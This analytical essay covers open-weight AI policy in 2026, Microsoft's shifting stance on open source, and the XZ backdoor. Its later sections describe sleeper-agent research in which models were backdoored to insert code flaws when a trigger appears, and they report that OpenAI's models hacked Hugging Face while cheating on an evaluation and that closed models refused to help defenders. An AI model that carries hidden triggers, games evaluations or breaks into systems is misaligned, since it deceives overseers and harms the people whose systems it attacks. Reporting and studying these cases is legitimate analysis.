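Lower prices and more hosts don't give outsiders a say in the next model. Nobel and colleagues argue that a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3, because Meta kept the training data. Programmers can propose a change to Linux and show what it does, but they can't propose a change to a model's training without knowing what that training was. So the developer alone chooses which languages to cover well or which answers to discourage, and everyone who builds on the model starts from those choices.

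Nobel and colleagues probably put too much weight on the training data, since an engineer who had all of it would still have needed Meta's computing budget. Outsiders have also changed large models more than the researchers expected in 2024, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 and Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, though both were well-funded companies. Volunteers improve llama.cpp for Nvidia's cards, but they get no say in what Nvidia makes next.

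Outsiders have had the most success with models that no large company wanted to build. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that makes speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities they came from. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. A small model costs little to train, so the people who need it, or an organisation close to them, can decide what it should do.

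Kelkar's point about software also applies to the general-purpose models most people encounter. A bank that builds its customer service on Qwen can change how the model answers, run it where it likes and replace it later. Its customers get the same chat window as before, though they may pay slightly lower fees.

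## Openness and safety as arguments to governments

Governments decide what their own offices buy and sometimes what anyone may use, so companies that gain or lose from openness lobby them about it. Their arguments are mostly about security and national strength, and Microsoft has used both to argue for and against openness.

### Microsoft against Linux

In August 1998 Vinod Valloppillil, a Microsoft programme manager, wrote a confidential memo that called open source a direct threat to the company's revenue, especially from server software. Somebody leaked it to Eric Raymond, who published it around Halloween with his own comments, and it became the first of the "Halloween documents". Valloppillil thought the best open-source programs matched commercial ones and that Microsoft could not beat them by frightening customers. He suggested extending the protocols, the shared rules that let programs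 on different computers communicate, to keep free servers out of the market. Microsoft confirmed the memo was genuine but said it was an engineer's analysis, not company policy.

Microsoft's executives tried to frighten people anyway. In February 2001 Jim Allchin, the head of Windows, told Bloomberg that he worried about the government encouraging open source, and that Microsoft had not done enough to teach policymakers about "the threat". In June the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, called Linux "a cancer" in a newspaper interview. He was referring to the GPL, and claimed that a company using any open-source software would have to open the rest of its own. That was wrong, because the GPL does not cover separate programs that merely run on Linux. Ballmer also objected to government funding for open source because it was "not available to commercial companies", although IBM was spending a billion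 dollars on Linux at the time.

In 2002 Edgar Villanueva, a member of Peru's congress, proposed that government offices use only free software. Microsoft's manager in Peru objected in a letter that this would discriminate against other suppliers. Villanueva answered that any company could still sell to the state if it supplied the source code, which the state needed to check for hidden remote control or leaks of data. The next year Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, interrupted a skiing holiday to see the mayor of Munich, and Microsoft cut its price by about a third. The city chose Linux for 14,000 computers anyway, though in 2017 it voted to go back to Windows.

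Microsoft also lobbied the US Defense Department. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2002 that the company had called open code less secure, because attackers could study it for flaws. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, found that the department was already running 115 open-source programs. It warned that a ban would weaken the department's defences against cyberattacks, since many of the department's security teams relied on this software. In 2003 the department decided to treat open source like any other software.

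Microsoft later changed sides, mostly because its business changed. Linux had competed with Windows, but a cloud provider can charge for a server whichever operating system the customer runs on it. In 2014 Microsoft's new chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that the company loved Linux. By 2018 about half the virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud ran it. That year Microsoft bought GitHub, the main website where open-source programmers keep their code, for $7.5 billion in shares. In 2020 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history". Attackers could read open code as easily in 2018 as in 2002, so new evidence about security probably had little to do with the change.

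### Kimi K3 and the open letter

American policy on open weights was fairly permissive before July 2026. The Biden administration had concluded in 2024 that there was too little evidence to restrict them, and Donald Trump's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to release them. Chinese models were a separate concern. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

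Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from an American model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and reports spread that some officials wanted to stop American companies from using any Chinese open weights.

It was not clear how they would do that. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), an Entity List proposal from the year before would have effectively banned American companies from using the models without a licence. This seems too strong. The list mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company, and Z.ai (Zhipu) was already on it when Amazon began selling access to its GLM 4.7 model.

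On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share a letter opposing restrictions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, counted about 25 signatories that day, and PPC Land counted 77 three days later. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives 235 by 2 August and says Microsoft shepherded the letter.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) opens with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, who rejected the belief that companies had to keep tight control of their code. Microsoft had been the best-known defender of that belief. The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They admit that nobody can control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they think the right response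 is to give defenders equally good models. They also think software has already shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

They also defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique, which Willison found surprising. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

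Neither China nor Kimi appears in the letter. An official could therefore accept nearly all of it and still ban Chinese models, as long as American companies released good ones instead. Senator Tom Cotton proposed something close to this five days later, when he asked the Commerce Secretary for a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models and for active support of an open American alternative (Cotton, 2026).

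### What the signatories sell

| Who | Main business in AI | What a ban on Chinese weights would probably do | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Chips | Reduce demand from people who run those models | Signed |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Rented computing and access to many developers' models | Leave them fewer models to sell | Signed |
| Replit, DoorDash, Perplexity | Products that use models | Raise their costs | Signed |
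| Reflection AI, Arcee AI | Open-weight models of their own | Remove their strongest competitors | Signed |
| Google, OpenAI | Mostly closed models | Reduce pressure on their prices | Signed late |
| Anthropic | Closed models | Reduce pressure on its prices | Did not sign, but opposed a ban |

Self-interest predicts the first three rows well. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, was open about this, telling Forlini (2026) that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). According to a story on Slashdot, SpaceX, another signatory, had agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, which makes the Kimi-based Composer 2.

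The American open-weight developers' decision to sign is harder to explain, since a ban limited to Chinese models would have sent them customers. They may have feared that the government would restrict all open weights next. Reflection also depends on Nvidia, which has invested about $800 million in it. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) points out that Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, yet Amazon signed. Elastic and Redis also signed, despite their licence disputes with Amazon.

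Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend of 25 July. OpenAI had earlier warned Washington about strong Chinese open models, but Forlini suggests that it was now more worried about officials deciding which models a company could offer. OpenAI had worked closely with the government before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and Anthropic had fared worse. The June order covered only foreign users, but it took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Google and OpenAI also release some smaller open-weight models, and they had little to lose by signing once so many of their customers and suppliers had signed.

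### Anthropic's statement

By then Anthropic was the only leading American developer that had not signed, and people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open weights without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said a ban on them would be protectionist.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government builds stronger models than the United States has and uses them for military superiority or repression. Whether those models were open would not matter, and the most dangerous might be one that China trained in secret for its army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open-weight models are riskier in this respect, but that stopping American companies from using them would not help, because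 "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Amodei asked for three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The first two would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The third would also apply to Anthropic, though large companies can afford testing more easily than small ones. The industry proposals he praises would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

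David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, attacked the testing proposal in August as "a DMV for AI" (Fortune, 2026), after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said it would hold up American models while China ignored the rules. Amodei had already conceded that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons. If China did not agree, American developers would wait for approval while anyone could still download an untested Chinese model.

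### What Washington did

No general ban followed. In early December 2026, most American companies could still use Chinese open weights, but the government had restricted its own use and tightened the rules on chips.

On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products that use DeepSeek, and to remove any they had. The signed order lists its release date as 24 July, the day of the open letter, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reports that the department's main reason was that data sent to DeepSeek is stored in China, where the government can demand it. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own app, but it doesn't apply to weights that an agency runs on its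 own machines, which need not send anything to China. The department also mentioned the potential for malware, which is harder to rule out.

China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and an abuse of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The State Department had also just sanctioned five Chinese companies, but over trade secrets that a former engineer took from Google, not over distillation or open weights.

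The government acted on the first of Amodei's measures in November. A Commerce Department rule now blocks Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). If the rule works, it will make the next Kimi model harder to train, but it won't affect the copies of K3 that people already have.

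Anthropic acted against distillation on its own. In October it said new technical defences had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of model reasoning that outsiders could extract. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Sacks thought such defences might reduce the need for government action.

Amodei had not asked for the kind of testing the administration adopted. It set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release but left out open-weight models. *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), from the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch, calls this exclusion strange. It does seem strange on safety grounds, because a developer can fix or withdraw a closed model after release, so reviewing a model beforehand matters more when it is open.

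Congress was considering several stricter rules. The China FIREWALL Act, a bill from October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill names ten Chinese developers and would extend a similar ban to models substantially derived from theirs, for example by fine-tuning or distillation. This ban would probably cover Cursor's Composer 2, and Cotton says defence contractors use Cursor. Neither measure had become law by mid-October. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes another bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

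Two House committees published a joint report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The comparison fits customers' growing dependence on a cheap supplier, but it fits the supplier's control less well because downloaded weights keep working without the developer. The committees first recommend building an American alternative and finding out which models companies already use.

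The last of these will be difficult, since modified models often have new names. Even the basic numbers are poor. Cotton cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. The estimate seems to come from a remark by Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, but he was talking only about start-ups that already used open models, which he put at 20% to 30% of the total.

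On 2 December the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Microsoft helped found the trade group in 1988 to fight people who copied software without paying.

### Many eyes and the XZ backdoor

The letter's security argument comes from Raymond, who wrote in "The Cathedral and the Bazaar" that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". If thousands of people can read a program, somebody will probably notice a flaw and somebody else will know how to fix it. Heartbleed was an accidental flaw that nobody noticed for two years. The XZ backdoor is a harder test of Raymond's argument because the attacker was trying to hide it.

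XZ is a compression tool that most versions of Linux include. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes to XZ's only maintainer. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that the maintainer was too slow and should accept help. Tan gained his trust over more than two years and took over publishing new versions. In February 2024 Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let the backdoor's owner run commands on many Linux servers.

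Tan had disguised part of the malicious code as test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public repository, where other programmers would normally read the code. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the malicious code about five weeks later. He noticed that remote logins on his machine were taking half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March. Linux distributors quickly withdrew the bad versions, which were mostly confined to test releases.

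Both sides can cite this case. Openness let a stranger take over an important program by being helpful, and hardly anyone was reading its code. Freund was looking into a delay, not auditing XZ, and might easily have ignored the delay. But because the source code was open, he could find the cause without anyone's permission, and others could check his work and repair the damage within days.

A closed program can do worse, as in 2020, when attackers put a backdoor into network software from SolarWinds, whose source code was not public. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and it went unnoticed for about nine months until FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, found it. These are only two cases, but they suggest that publishing code makes a flaw easier to investigate once somebody suspects it, though it doesn't ensure that anyone will look.

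### What is different about weights

Nobody can read a model's weights line by line, as a programmer can read XZ's source code. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. A developer could hide something similar in an open-weight model, and outsiders who did not know the trigger might test the model for months without finding it.

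Cotton is therefore right that an audit gives only limited assurance, though this is true of American models too. He also says Chinese models write less secure code for American users, citing Booz Allen, a contractor that sells cybersecurity services to the government. Outsiders can at least test that claim by downloading the weights. They can run a model thousands of times, look at its internal calculations and retrain it to see what changes. With a closed model, they can do only what the developer allows.

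A second difference is that anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The House committees estimated that this would cost a few thousand dollars for Zhipu's newest model. NIST, the US standards agency, called that model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber work. An unnamed American developer told the committees that the model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That developer may well compete with Zhipu, so NIST's finding is better evidence.

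Developers may be able to make safeguards harder to remove by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model. The non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute tried this in 2025 by filtering texts about biological threats out of the training data. The resulting models resisted retraining on as much as 300 million tokens of such material, but they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Amodei mentions related research by Anthropic and AE Studio.

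Finally, developers have no good way to repair a model once they have released its weights. Nobody could recall the bad copies of XZ either, but most people who had one wanted the fix, because the flaw put their own machines at risk. Public scrutiny may find a problem in an open model, but a person who misuses the model puts other people at risk and has no reason to install a safer version. The developer of a closed model can change it for everyone at once and ban an abusive customer.

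### The case against relying on closed models

Closed models have safety failures too. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its own models had hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an internal evaluation, according to Forlini. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face defend itself, so the company turned to an open one. Attackers and defenders often ask about the same flaws, so a model that refuses attackers will often refuse defenders as well.

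A closed developer could give approved security teams a model with fewer restrictions, but the developer would decide who counts as a defender. A small company or a foreign hospital might not be approved. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible, but says that restricting access may favour large AI companies and that sophisticated attackers will get powerful models anyway.

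Less sophisticated attackers may be the bigger concern. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. The reports are evidence that people use open models for serious crime, but they don't show how much the model helped, since the attacker might have succeeded with a different tool or by tricking a closed model.

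Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers depends a lot on the kind of attack. A bank can use a model to find flaws in its own software and fix them within days. Amodei worries about biology, where an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus while developing and distributing vaccines takes years. The signatories argue almost entirely from software, where their case is strongest.

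### Arguments from companies with something to gain

Microsoft's interest in selling Windows was a good reason to doubt its warnings about open code in 2002, but the warnings could still have been true. MITRE, which had no operating system to sell, settled much of the question by studying what open code the Defense Department used and what would happen without it. Tests by NIST or Britain's AI Security Institute can do the same for claims about AI models, as long as the testers don't depend on the companies for money or access.

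A company's statement usually deserves more weight when it goes against the company's interest. Anthropic would gain from a ban on Chinese models, so Amodei's argument that a ban would do little for safety is fairly persuasive. The signatories' admission that nobody can control released weights is persuasive for the same reason. But Amodei published his statement under public pressure, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and after many of its customers and partners had signed the letter. Supporting a ban might have hurt the company more than it helped.

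Another useful check is whether the proposed remedy fits the danger. Ballmer described a legal risk in the GPL, but he wanted governments to stop funding open source, even though most of it could have been released under other licences. Anthropic's remedies fit its stated fears better, but export controls on chips would help its sales even if those fears were exaggerated. The public money for computing power that Nvidia supports would help researchers, but much of it would go to Nvidia and the cloud companies that signed alongside it.

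The weakest part of the letter is the phrase "premature restrictions", because the signatories never say what evidence would make a restriction timely. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for many cyberattacks, since victims can usually recover and defenders learn from each one. The attack on the South Korean banks would seem to count as a demonstrated harm if investigators confirm the model's role. But if a model could help someone start a pandemic, restricting it after a demonstrated harm would be too late. Amodei's proposal to test models before release makes more sense for that kind of risk, even though his company could afford the tests more easily than most of its competitors.
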